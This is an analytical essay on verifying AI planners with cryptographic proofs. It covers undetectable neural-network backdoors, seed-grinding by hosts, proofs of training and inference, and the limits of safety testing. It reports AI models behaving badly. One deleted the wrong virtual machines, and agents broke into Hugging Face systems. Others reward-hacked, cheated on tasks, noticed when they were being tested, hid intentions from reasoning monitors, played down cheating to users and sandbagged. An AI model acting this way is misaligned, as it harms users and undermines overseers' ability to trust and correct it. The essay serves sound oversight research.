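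To the bank, the tampered weights look like ordinary draws from a normal distribution. To tell the difference, it would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers relies on such lattice problems being hard. Goldwasser and colleagues also have a version for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a more common type of unit, under a different hardness assumption.

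Bob did something similar in the oblivious transfer, when he sent the number 8 because he already knew its preimage. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes an even closer parallel. Its networks can have many layers, but the first must be a frozen random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must roughly preserve distances. Every such network has pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs, and nobody can find these pairs efficiently. A cheating trainer picks the difference between the two inputs first and then draws the matrix to fit. This matrix has almost the same distribution as an honest one, so even unlimited computing power would hardly help an inspector detect the cheating. The cheater knows the difference and can add it to any input without noticeably changing the output.

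Collins, Cumberland and colleagues needed only two standard Python libraries to plant the 2022 backdoor, in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (September 2026). Their networks took 64 to 128 input numbers and had 600 to 2,400 hidden units. In the main test, the backdoored model was right 68.8 per cent of the time and a clean one 68.4 per cent. The key reversed 87 per cent of the backdoored model's decisions, and over 99 per cent after a change of parameters, while a random key reversed about half.

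Collins and colleagues ran six statistical tests, and none detected a difference between backdoored and clean models. This is weak evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, because the tests were general-purpose and nobody tried to design an attack on it. They acknowledge that they did not test adaptive detection and that networks this small may not be cryptographically secure. The case for undetectability still depends on the 2022 proof and its hardness assumption.

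These networks also differ greatly from a planner. Developers normally train all the layers of a language model, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether backdoors of this kind survive further training. A construction from 2024 covers some language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical, and even its models without a backdoor must contain deliberately scrambled circuits. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, in the 2022 construction for random Fourier features, an attacker without the key can efficiently find more effective changes to the input than the key provides. So nobody has shown that today's planners could have such backdoors. But the results refute the general argument that reviewers are safe if they can see the weights and know the training followed the rules.

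### Drawing the randomness for training

Goldwasser and colleagues name three ways to protect training against this kind of tampering. All of them have a counterpart in Goldreich's coin generation.

| Remedy | Counterpart in the compiler | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier supplies the randomness | Alice's reply in each toss | A verifier who colludes with the developer can supply bits that the developer chose |
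| The learner proves that it sampled the randomness correctly | Bob's proof that his tape results from the tosses | The proof is worthless if the learner could choose the underlying bits |
| Several servers toss coins jointly | The toss with many parties | All the servers may be dishonest, or one may stop the toss |

The compiler combines these ideas because a proof alone would not be enough. If the developer only had to show that *some* random bits produce its initial weights, it could search for bits that produce the tampered ones, just as Bob could truthfully explain his 8.

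*Verifiable Dropout* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of the second remedy to dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. A dishonest trainer can switch off particular units to weaken the model or give it hidden behaviour, then blame any odd results on chance, and nobody can disprove this from ordinary logs. In the paper's system, the trainer signs a text that names the model, training step, data batch and layer, together with a fresh number from the verifier. A hash of the signature becomes the seed. The trainer then proves in zero knowledge that it applied the pattern generated from this seed, because otherwise it could derive one pattern and use another.

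However, the signature scheme they use, Ed25519, gives a single signature per text only if the signer follows the standard signing procedure, and the verifier can't check that. A trainer could depart from the procedure, make many valid signatures of the same text, and keep the one that gives the seed it prefers. A true verifiable random function would prevent this, because it allows only one valid output for each key and input, but the trainer would have to fix its key before seeing the verifier's number. Proving is also slow, so Lee and colleagues suggest checking only a random sample of the layers or steps.

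A trainer can benefit from choosing among seeds without using any cryptography. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues trained simple classifiers on five datasets with 1,000 different seeds each, changing nothing else. They looked at predictions a reference model had made with some confidence, with a probability below 45 or above 55 per cent. Depending on the dataset, between 1.5 and 13.5 per cent of these predictions were reversed by at least one seed. A bank's supplier who wants a particular applicant approved could therefore train 1,000 models, keep one that approves him and truthfully prove that it followed the training method.

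Tan and colleagues find drawbacks in all the usual sources of seeds. If the verifier supplies the seed, the developer has to train the model again for every new verifier. A public beacon, a service that regularly publishes random numbers, avoids this but is one more thing to trust. The developer would also have to announce in advance which of the beacon's numbers it will use, or it could wait for one it likes. If the developer instead derives the seed by hashing its commitment to the training data, it can make new commitments to the same data until it gets a seed it likes, because it chooses the randomness in each commitment.

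They therefore avoid the seed and prove that the final weights are close to the best ones for the data. If the training problem has a single optimum and includes a penalty of strength λ on large weights, the distance to the optimum is at most the length of the gradient divided by λ. The gradient is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and it is zero at the optimum. With λ = 0.25 and a gradient of length 0.0025, the weights are within 0.01 of the optimum. In the experiments, no model that close to the optimum reversed a confident prediction. This works well for simple classifiers, but the usual way of training a large language model has no single optimum to compare with.

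### What a proof of training covers

A proof of training shows that a model's weights came from a particular training method and dataset. Kaizen, the system presented in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), does this without revealing the weights or the data. The proof has to cover every training step, in which the model processes some data, an algorithm calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and the weights are adjusted to reduce it.

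Proving that a model was trained correctly is much harder than proving a single answer. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) started with logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. Kaizen handles a network with about ten million weights, but takes 882 seconds to prove each training step, so 10,000 steps would take 102 days. A large language model has thousands of times as many weights, and its training can take far more steps.

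*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) handles larger models by proving only how the finished model scores on test texts. Its name stands for "zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models", but the system proves nothing about the training run. The developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses the texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. The auditor chooses after the commitment because a developer who knew the texts in advance could train the model to do well on exactly those.

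For four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds on a text of 512 tokens, and verification takes less than half a second. The largest of their 14 model configurations has 13 billion parameters and takes 131 seconds. They calculated these figures by timing individual operations on artificial numbers and adding up the results according to how often each model uses them, with some values interpolated, rather than by timing complete proofs. Committing to the weights takes another two to three and a half minutes for the four smaller models, but the developer has to do it only once per model.

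Such a certificate would help reviewers check whether a planner is as capable as its developer claims. It does little against backdoors, because the auditor's texts will almost certainly not contain the secret trigger. A developer could also pass with weights copied from a competitor. Liang and colleagues say the certificate should not be taken as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

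Even a full proof of training would not show that the data and the training objective were good. Suppose the training data for the accelerator planner contain 500 invented reports that praise one company's magnets, or the objective rewards plans that sound convincing to people in a hurry. The developer can commit to the data, follow the method exactly and prove every step, and the planner will still favour those magnets or write persuasive plans that don't work.

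The commitment is still useful because the developer can't swap the data later if someone finds the invented reports. Tan and colleagues mention that a developer can also prove that it did not use certain data. But the reviewers have to know which data to ask about, which is the same difficulty as with the copied novel.

Goldwasser and colleagues see a related limit to their remedies, which work if the client specifies the training and the provider only supplies the computers. The problem is much harder if the provider also contributes the expertise. Companies that develop AI planners choose the data, the objective and the method themselves, so a proof of training from them becomes useful only once somebody else has examined and approved these choices.

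### The prompt and the documents in it

The reviewers write only part of the prompt. The host's scaffold adds instructions and looks up documents that strangers may have written. The proof should therefore refer to a hash of the entire prompt, and the reviewers need to see what went into it, or at least have a proof that it was assembled according to approved rules.

Fixing only the reviewers' words is not enough, because the host can run the model privately as often as it likes and test how the plan changes with anything left open. Suppose the prompt must include ten particular documents but may list them in any order. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, and some of them may lead to a plan that suits the host. If the host may also choose the ten documents from 20 that fit the request, it has about 670 billion prompts to choose from, and it can prove the model's answer to any of them.

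To prevent this, the reviewers can approve a rule for selecting and ordering the documents, and have the developer commit to the database before the request arrives. A proof that the scaffold ran correctly then also covers the selection. The rule has to specify how to break ties, where to cut off long documents, and small details such as the date at the top of the prompt, since the host could otherwise adjust any of these to influence the planner's output.

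This stops the host from choosing among the documents, but an outsider who expects a request about accelerators can still place a misleading report in the database beforehand, and the approved rule will correctly retrieve it. Proofs of origin, like the ones in *Binding Agent ID*, show where a document came from but not whether it is true. Live web searches are even harder to control, because nobody can commit to their results in advance. A host that is allowed to repeat a search can keep the results it likes, so the log has to include every search, not just the ones whose results ended up in the prompt.

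Controlling the prompt also gives some protection against backdoors in the weights. The loan applicant had to put the key into his application to get his loan. Likewise, someone who has planted a backdoor in a planner needs a way to get the trigger into its input, perhaps through a document. Collins and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that if the same key appears in many otherwise unrelated inputs, a pattern could be visible in the logs even when none is visible in the weights.

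The host must also fix the prompt before it learns the seed, just as Bob had to commit to his input before he got his tape. If it knew the seed first, it could try the 3.6 million possible orders of the documents until one gave the plan it wanted.

### Free retries

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random. The seed determines all these picks, so the same weights and prompt can produce many different plans with different seeds. The host chooses the seed unless the reviewers object.

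Suppose that one seed in 1,000 leads to an accelerator plan that leaves out a safety valve, and that the host wants this plan because it is cheaper to build. With a single random seed, its chance of getting it is 0.1 per cent. If it tries 1,000 seeds, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

With 5,000 seeds, it is over 99 per cent. The attack takes fairly little computing, because the host has to prove only the run it keeps, and producing a plan takes much less computing than proving it. The host's proof is valid because the approved model did write this plan from the approved prompt.

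A host that can discard runs can still influence the plan, even if it doesn't choose the seed. Suppose the reviewers draw every seed but supply a new one whenever the host reports a crash. The host can then report a crash each time the plan includes the valve. Within 1,000 runs, it again has a 63 per cent chance of getting the plan it wants, and if the reviewers keep supplying new seeds, it is almost certain to succeed eventually.

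Both methods give the reviewers the same distribution of plans. If the plans the host is willing to deliver have total probability P, each becomes 1/P times as likely as before. With P = 0.001, a plan that an honest host would deliver once in 5,000 requests now arrives once in five. Bob did the same thing when he quit every coin toss that came up 0.

The reviewers can prevent this by fixing everything in advance and keeping a complete log.

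1. The developer commits to the weights and the scaffold.
2. The reviewers give the request a number, and the log records the full prompt under that number.
3. The host and the reviewers toss coins for the seed, and the log records the result.
4. The host delivers the plan with its proof, or the log records a failure.

Because the weights, the prompt and the seed determine the output, each numbered request has exactly one valid plan. This requires an exact proof rather than a test that tolerates rounding differences. If the computer crashes, the host can run the request again with the same seed and get the same plan, so it doesn't need a new seed. A host that still fails to deliver the plan is probably hiding something.

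The host can still refuse to deliver a plan, but it cannot replace the plan with one it prefers. If the reviewers allow new seeds, the log still limits the damage. With three seeds, the chance of getting the plan without the valve is about 0.3 per cent. The reviewers should also count a request resubmitted with one word changed as a new draw.

The seed, unlike Bob's tape, doesn't usually have to stay secret, so an ordinary coin toss with one commitment can replace Goldreich's more complex coin generation. The reviewers could pick the seed themselves after the prompt is final, but a joint toss also protects against a reviewer who secretly works for the host. If several organisations rely on the same plan, they can all take part in the toss. The seed is random if at least one participant is honest and everyone commits before anyone reveals a bit.

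Some procedures use many seeds. In Drexler's model, for example, critics help to choose among many drafts. If the host could decide which drafts the critics see, it could again retry until it got one it wanted. The approved procedure should therefore derive, say, 100 seeds from one joint toss and require the host to deliver all 100 drafts. Even with an honest host, the critics will then see the plan without the valve in about 9.5 per cent of requests (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰).

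## Is the approved procedure safe when it is followed?

The first two premises are that each request has exactly one valid plan and that the host can prove it delivered that plan. Even if both hold, the plan must also be safe to act on, which is the third premise. Goldreich's compiler likewise does not establish that Π is safe to follow. Cryptographers prove that separately, but nobody has such a proof for an AI planner.

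### What the security proof supplies

The security proof for the circuit protocol covers every pair of inputs. It shows that anyone who could tell the simulator's fake messages from real ones could also guess the mask bits in the oblivious transfer. So a designer who accepts one assumption about trapdoor permutations doesn't have to test the protocol on any inputs.

For a planner that runs a fixed model, the corresponding claim would be:

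for every permitted prompt q and every seed r, the plan Run(W, r, q) is acceptable.

The first obstacle is that nobody can write down which plans are acceptable for every request. Barak and colleagues, by contrast, can write an auction as a function that tells each bidder only whether their bid was the highest. The second obstacle is that there are too many prompts to check individually, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens. A protocol can also have an astronomical number of inputs, but its simple structure allows one argument to cover them all. Researchers know of no comparable structure in the weights of a large language model.

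Each of the four candidates for the approved procedure needs its own version of this proof:

| Approved procedure | What someone would have to prove | What reviewers have instead |
|---|---|---|
| Running a fixed model | Its plan is acceptable for every prompt and seed | Tests on samples, and partial readings of the network's internal state |
| Using a model from a stated training run | This method and these data always produce such a model | Experience with earlier models, and tests of the new one |
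| Searching with an approved world model and objective | The model matches the world, and the objective rules out every unacceptable plan | Proofs about the search algorithm, and tests of the world model |
| Reasoning in steps that people can follow | The steps really led to the plan, and people notice every unsafe one | Measurements of how often people or monitoring software catch known faults |

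The search is the part most like cryptography, because someone could prove that the algorithm always returns the design with the best score. But the score depends on the world model, and searching makes the model's errors more dangerous. Suppose 10,000 accelerator designs are equally risky, and the model's risk estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The search picks the design with the lowest estimate, which on average is about 3.9 points too low. With a million designs, the error is about 4.9 points.

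### What tests of a trained model cover

A fixed language model is the easiest of the four to deploy, and most of the evidence for its safety comes from tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that nobody can test a model in every possible environment, so the company relies on proxies: fixed sets of tasks, observations from training and real use, and AI agents that look for ways to make a model misbehave.

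Tests on a sample can miss rare failures. If one request in 100,000 leads to a harmful plan, 10,000 random tests will find no failures about 90 per cent of the time. At that rate, the planner would produce about ten harmful plans in its first million requests. In general, n random tests without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This bound applies only to requests similar to those in the tests.

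A protocol has to be safe even on the worst input, because a cheater can choose that input. Testers can imitate a cheater by searching for bad inputs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards on many different requests. The best attack it found initially had a 10 per cent success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks. The attack stopped working after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, but OpenAI still thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model.

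Looking inside the network does not establish whether the procedure is safe either. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, runs with classifiers that monitor its internal activations, the numbers passed between its layers, for patterns that precede harmful replies. The monitoring system that includes these classifiers detected 80.6 per cent of the cybersecurity cases in a deliberately difficult test set. The classifiers must be retrained for each model because the patterns differ.

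A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may notice tests less often, or it may notice them without writing it down. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, reports the opposite trend for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with much higher awareness of being tested.

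METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR found it reassuring that such faults were easy to see, since this suggests OpenAI would also notice worse ones. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to evade detection, which ordinary testing before release cannot rule out.

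Developers have to draw conclusions from this kind of evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about likelihood, not a proof for all inputs. If someone planted an undetectable backdoor in a language model, the test results could all stay the same.

### A valid proof of a harmful plan

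The main objection to the proposal is that the proved statement, p = Run(W, r, q), contains no condition on what the plan p does. If the approved model writes a plan that leaves out the safety valve, the statement is still true, and completeness guarantees that an honest host can produce a proof that the reviewers' software will accept.

In an everyday example from OpenAI's system card, a user had allowed GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. When the model couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on those, which may have destroyed unsaved work. A proof of inference would still have been valid, because the right model did make that choice.

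A much more serious case followed in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was running in its own cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company had trained for persistence and for working with other agents, and did not intend to release. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the same two models and puts the number of agents in the attack at about 700.

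So these were the models OpenAI meant to run, with some safeguards deliberately switched off to measure what the models could do. If both accounts are right, every proof of inference would presumably have been valid, because the agents' outputs came from the intended weights. The attack did not require anyone to swap or alter a model.

Proofs of training would probably not have helped either. OpenAI later found that some training tasks had rewarded the models for getting results in ways the task designers had not intended, and that this behaviour became more common as training went on. A proof that the company had followed its training method would still have been valid, because those rewards were part of the method.

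The answer changes if the approval covers more than the weights. OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that the tendency to attack systems outside the task can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. If a regulator had approved GPT-5.6 Sol only in that configuration, the July runs could not have produced valid proofs that they followed the approved procedure. The lack of proofs would have stopped the GPT-5.6 agents only if some system had refused to carry out their actions without one. It would not have exposed any deception, because OpenAI was not pretending to use the customer configuration.

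Proofs might still have helped the investigators. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, working largely from transcripts and messages the company gave them. With proofs, they could have checked for themselves which model wrote each reply.

The case also shows how much a test result depends on the situation. In the system card, published on 9 July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor, but that the absolute rates were low. After the break-in, OpenAI built a new test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task. Without the customer safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, according to OpenAI. The next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, did so in none of the cases. This is a clear improvement, but on a known failure that had already done damage.

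### Tying the tested model to the one in use

Proofs of inference do not by themselves show that a model is safe. The best argument for them is that test results are useful only if they concern the model people actually use, and at present people have to take the provider's word for that. According to Help Net Security, an outside evaluator cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one being served. METR, for example, tested what OpenAI supplied as the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models can also change under the same name. OpenAI notes in its system card that scores for models already on the market come from recent versions and may differ slightly from those published at launch.

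Proofs could close this gap as follows.

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights and the software around them.
2. The evaluator tests the model and receives a proof with each reply.
3. The evaluator publishes the results together with the commitment.
4. The host proves every later plan against the same commitment.

This excludes a cheaper or more dangerous substitute, weights that someone changed after the tests, and text that someone edited on its way to the user. It would be useful to several groups:

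| User | What the proof lets them check |
|---|---|
| Regulator | The model in use is the one the developer submitted for approval |
| Outside evaluator | The model it tested is the one customers get |
| Customer | The model named by the provider really wrote the plan |

The AZB's *Anthropic Develops FlashProve to Verify the Identity of AI Models* mentions two other uses. A business could show that a particular model had reviewed its plans, and a software company could show that a leading model had checked its code for security flaws. Anthropic reportedly has no current plans to use FlashProve in its own services.

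Let h(q) be the probability that the model writes a harmful plan for input q. Testers estimate the average of h over their test inputs, while users care about its average over their own requests. If the host can swap models, h may differ between testing and use. The proof prevents this, but the averages can still differ because the inputs do. Suppose a model oversteps its limits in 48 per cent of very hard tasks and never otherwise. If 1 per cent of the test tasks are very hard, the measured rate is about 0.5 per cent. If 10 per cent of real tasks are very hard, the rate in use is 4.8 per cent.

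The inputs would matter less if test inputs were indistinguishable from real ones, as a simulator's fake messages are from real messages. OpenAI tries to approach this by having a new model continue old conversations while another model imitates the replies of the new model's tools. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to say which of two coding sessions was the original, it chose the imitation 42 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected for a perfect imitation. That is encouraging, but cryptographers require that *no* efficient test can do noticeably better than chance.

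Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real programming work, in a study described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models wrote that they were being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of the test cases and in 5 to 24 per cent of the real ones. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect they are being tested.

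A possible reason is that the models often misunderstood the test. They succeeded 61 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23 per cent of the time when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material. The researchers caution that they matched test and real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample. Still, models that scored better in the test tended to do better in real use, so the test helped show which model to prefer. Proofs of inference would make such comparisons more reliable, although the test results would not directly give the failure rate in real use.

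The commitment also has to cover the configuration, but developers often test a model without its outer safeguards, to see how it behaves on its own, and then sell it with them. The tested and served systems have the same weights but different software, so a proof that they match in both would fail. The evaluator must either test the served system as well or argue that the added safeguards can only reduce harm.

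### Approving only what people can analyse

Reviewers could respond by refusing to approve any procedure they cannot analyse. They might allow a search based on known physics, for example, but not a language model. The third premise would then be easier to defend, but the planner could no longer produce plans that depend on knowledge nobody has put into the world model. This may be tolerable for designing the accelerator's magnets. But a plan for getting ten countries to pay for the accelerator depends on how governments behave, which nobody can describe with reliable equations.

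A transparent search is also slow. If a design involves 60 decisions with ten options each, there are 10⁶⁰ possible designs, and a computer that checks a billion per second can check only about 3 × 10¹⁶ in a year. A trained network can guess which designs are worth checking. Reviewers could let it suggest designs and leave the choice to the part they can analyse. That would recover some of the lost capability, but safety would then depend entirely on the world model and the objective, whose errors the search tends to exploit.

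Requiring readable reasoning probably sacrifices less performance at present, because language models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve only math problems that take a person about 3.6 minutes when it didn't write out its reasoning. Mowshowitz reports that Gemini 4 Argon can often hide its intentions from software that reads its reasoning, but performs worse on hard tasks when it hides them.

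Reading the model's reasoning is also useful. In the institute's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning often described its own strategy as cheating, but its reports to the user played this down or left it out. Monitors that saw the reasoning were much more reliable than those that saw only the actions. If the approved procedure requires the host to deliver the reasoning with the plan, a proof of inference can show that nobody edited the reasoning, but not that it contains everything that influenced the plan.

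This option may become weaker over time. OpenAI reports in the GPT-6 Astra system card that monitoring had become harder than with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly better than its predecessor at controlling how it wrote its reasoning when told to, but it succeeded in only 1.3 per cent of texts about 5,000 tokens long. A procedure that people can follow today may need to be approved again for each new model.

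### A planner that withholds plans

If one party aborts the compiled protocol, the other gets a failure symbol, so both know that the run has failed. The reviewers' log also shows a failure when a *host* fails to deliver. But a planner can withhold a plan by answering that no workable plan exists, which is an ordinary output of the approved procedure and comes with a valid proof.

Such answers can influence a decision even if none of the plans is harmful. Suppose the reviewers ask for five accelerator designs, each with magnets from a different company. The planner produces a good design for one company and reports that the other four are impossible. The reviewers will probably build the one they have. That design is safe, so checking it reveals nothing wrong. Bob could also bias a coin toss by quitting whenever he disliked the result, but Alice could see each time he quit.

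The reviewers can catch the planner only if they know that a better answer existed, and often they can't know this. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the benchmark OpenAI was using in July, and the benchmark's creators think some may be impossible. A refusal could therefore be an honest report that the task is impossible, a result of limited ability, or a deliberate choice.

Patterns over many requests are easier to detect. If a planner refuses 10 per cent of 200 requests about one company and 25 per cent of 200 equally difficult requests about another, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 10,000 times. This comparison doesn't help with a single important request.

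Evaluators can also test for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. When Apollo gave GPT-5.6 Sol a reason to answer questions wrongly, the model's accuracy did not drop. But in another of Apollo's sandbagging tests, the model completely misjudged the test's purpose in about 70 per cent of samples, which makes its behaviour there harder to interpret.

Goldreich's second compiler lets the other parties finish the protocol when one leaves, as long as a majority are honest. Reviewers can do something similar by asking planners from several developers for a design. If one planner finds a design that another refused to provide because it was "impossible", that refusal becomes suspicious. But planners trained on much the same data may all miss the same design, so their agreement is weak evidence that none exists.

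### When carrying out the plan does the harm

Definitions of secure computation take the agreed output as given. If the output reveals too much, the parties chose the wrong function, and the protocol is not at fault. A planner's output is a plan, and carrying it out could hurt people. Reviewers therefore have to worry most about whether the output itself is safe, which the cryptographic definitions do not cover.

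The reviewers do have one advantage over Alice. She cannot take her bit back once Bob has learned it, but a plan has no effect until it is carried out. The reviewers can have it carried out in small steps, as Drexler suggests, or behind a gateway like that of Rhodes and Kang, and stop when something looks wrong. This works less well if the steps look harmless until the last one, or if stopping partway would cause problems of its own.

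The acceptable failure rate also depends on how much damage a plan could do. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.1 per cent. If a harmful plan would cost 10,000 dollars, the expected loss is at most ten dollars per plan, which many users would accept. If it would cost a billion dollars, the expected loss could be as high as a million dollars per plan. Lowering that limit to ten dollars would take about 300 million tests without a failure. Cryptographers can make the chance of successful cheating negligible by using longer keys or repeating a proof, but repeating the same test does not make a planner safer.

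Plans can also be dangerous together even when each is harmless on its own. Suppose one plan shuts down the accelerator's backup cooling for a week of maintenance, and another, written for a different request, runs the main cooling at its limit during the same week. There is a theorem that compiled protocols stay secure when people run them one after another, but no such theorem exists for plans, so the reviewers have to check each new plan against all the plans they have already approved.

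## Proving that the plan is acceptable instead of how it was made

A proof of inference shows only how a plan was produced, so it can be valid even if the plan is harmful. For some tasks, reviewers can instead ask for a proof that the plan itself is acceptable. This is a smaller claim than one about everything a model might write for any prompt and seed.

### One route, two proofs

Suppose a planner has to find the shortest route from S to T on an approved map with four two-way roads: S–A with length 2, A–T with 5, S–B with 4 and B–T with 1. It proposes S–B–T, which has length 5.

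A proof of procedure would show that a shortest-path algorithm, run on the approved map, returned this route. It has to cover every step the algorithm took, and the reviewers also have to know that the algorithm is correct.

The alternative is a certificate, extra information that makes a claim easy to check. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares it to a proof in a book, which a reader can check without asking the author anything. Here, the certificate numbers the places S = 0, A = 2, B = 4 and T = 5. The reviewers check that no road is shorter than the difference between the numbers at its ends.

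| Road | Length | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| S–A | 2 | 2 |
| A–T | 5 | 3 |
| S–B | 4 | 4 |
| B–T | 1 | 1 |

Every route from S to T has to get from 0 to 5, and a road of length w can add at most w. So every route is at least 5 long, and none is shorter than S–B–T.

If the planner claimed that S–A–T, with length 7, was the shortest route, it would have to assign S and T numbers that are 7 apart. But the roads S–B and B–T allow a difference of at most 4 + 1 = 5, so no valid certificate for that claim exists. This conclusion requires no cryptographic assumption.

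It also doesn't matter who made the certificate. The numbers above are the distances from S, but the reviewers don't need to know that, and the certificate would still be valid if A's number were changed to 1. A host that swapped the model or tried 1,000 seeds would gain nothing, because it would still have to deliver a shortest route.

For a map with a million roads, the check takes a million subtractions and comparisons, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. Ordinary shortest-path algorithms are fast too, so the reviewers could run one themselves. The certificate saves much more work if the route came from a language model, whose computation takes far more computing to prove. It also replaces the lengthy proof that a search compared 10,000 drafts, since the four numbers show that no other route is better, even among those nobody tried.

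Neither proof can correct errors in the map. If the map shows a bridge between B and T that has closed, both proofs for S–B–T are still valid, but the driver can't get across.

Some claims have no known certificate of this kind. Suppose a van has to visit 40 towns and return. Anyone can check that a proposed tour visits them all and is shorter than 900 kilometres, but nobody knows how to give a short certificate, for every map, that no shorter tour exists. So it is often better for reviewers to ask for a plan that is good enough than for the best one.

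### Models that learn to prove their answers

A model that finds good answers may be unable to prove them. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train models to do both. They start with a verifier V, a fixed program that people have written for one task. V must be sound: for every question x, every wrong answer y and every prover, however powerful,

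Pr[V accepts y as the answer to x] ≤ s,

where s is a small number. The model's verifiability β is the probability that it gives an answer and convinces V of it, when the questions come from a particular distribution. The model is then right with probability at least β − s.

Soundness holds for every question, so a user can rely on an accepted answer even if the question is nothing like the training data. Verifiability is only an average and may fall when the questions change, but the user will notice because V will reject more answers. Ordinary tests of a planner don't have this advantage, since an unfamiliar request can produce a bad plan that looks the same as a good one.

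Amit and colleagues tried this with greatest common divisors of numbers up to 10,000. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6, and the certificate is the pair (−1, 3), because

84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6.

V checks this equation and that 6 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 also divides the left side of the equation, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. V therefore never accepts a wrong answer, and s is 0.

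They trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters in several ways and tested it on 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The intermediate steps come from Euclid's algorithm, the usual way to find the greatest common divisor. Models trained on some of these steps proved more answers correct than they could have by carrying out only as many steps as they had been shown. Training with rewards also worked, but took four million iterations instead of 100,000.

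Proving was harder to learn than answering. After training on plain proofs, the model answered correctly almost 99 per cent of the time, but a user who insisted on proofs would have had to reject about two in five of its answers. Training on proofs with intermediate steps reduced this to one in 25.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to supply certificates. It is weak evidence about planning, because any computer can find a greatest common divisor quickly and the correct answer has an exact definition. Amit and colleagues also need a separate model for each task. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains the verifier as well, which might help with tasks for which nobody can write a verifier. But a trained verifier can miss some kinds of error, and reviewers would again depend on tests to find out which.

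### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

davidad and his co-authors apply the same idea to actions in the physical world in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their verifier has to produce a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm according to a world model. In the route example, the map is the world model, "no route is shorter" is the specification, and the program that checks the four numbers is the verifier.

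The most common criticism concerns the world model. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the framework only moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the model matches reality. He would prefer people to work directly on identifying the threats that worry them.

Nora Ammann, one of davidad's collaborators, answers this criticism in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that the guarantee is only about a model, but points out that a model can be true without being exact. Suppose the map gives a travel time of 4 to 6 minutes for S–B and 1 to 2 minutes for B–T. The planner can then prove that S–B–T takes at most 8 minutes, provided the actual times fall within those ranges.

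This caution makes the provable claims weaker. If S–A takes 2 to 3 minutes and A–T takes 5 to 8, the planner can no longer prove that S–B–T is the fastest route, because S–A–T might take 7 minutes on a day when S–B–T takes 8. The ranges also don't cover a closed bridge. Ammann therefore wants a monitor that compares the model with what happens and switches to a cautious backup system if they differ. The verifier then has less to prove. For example, it could approve a van's next stretch of road if the van could still reach a depot afterwards.

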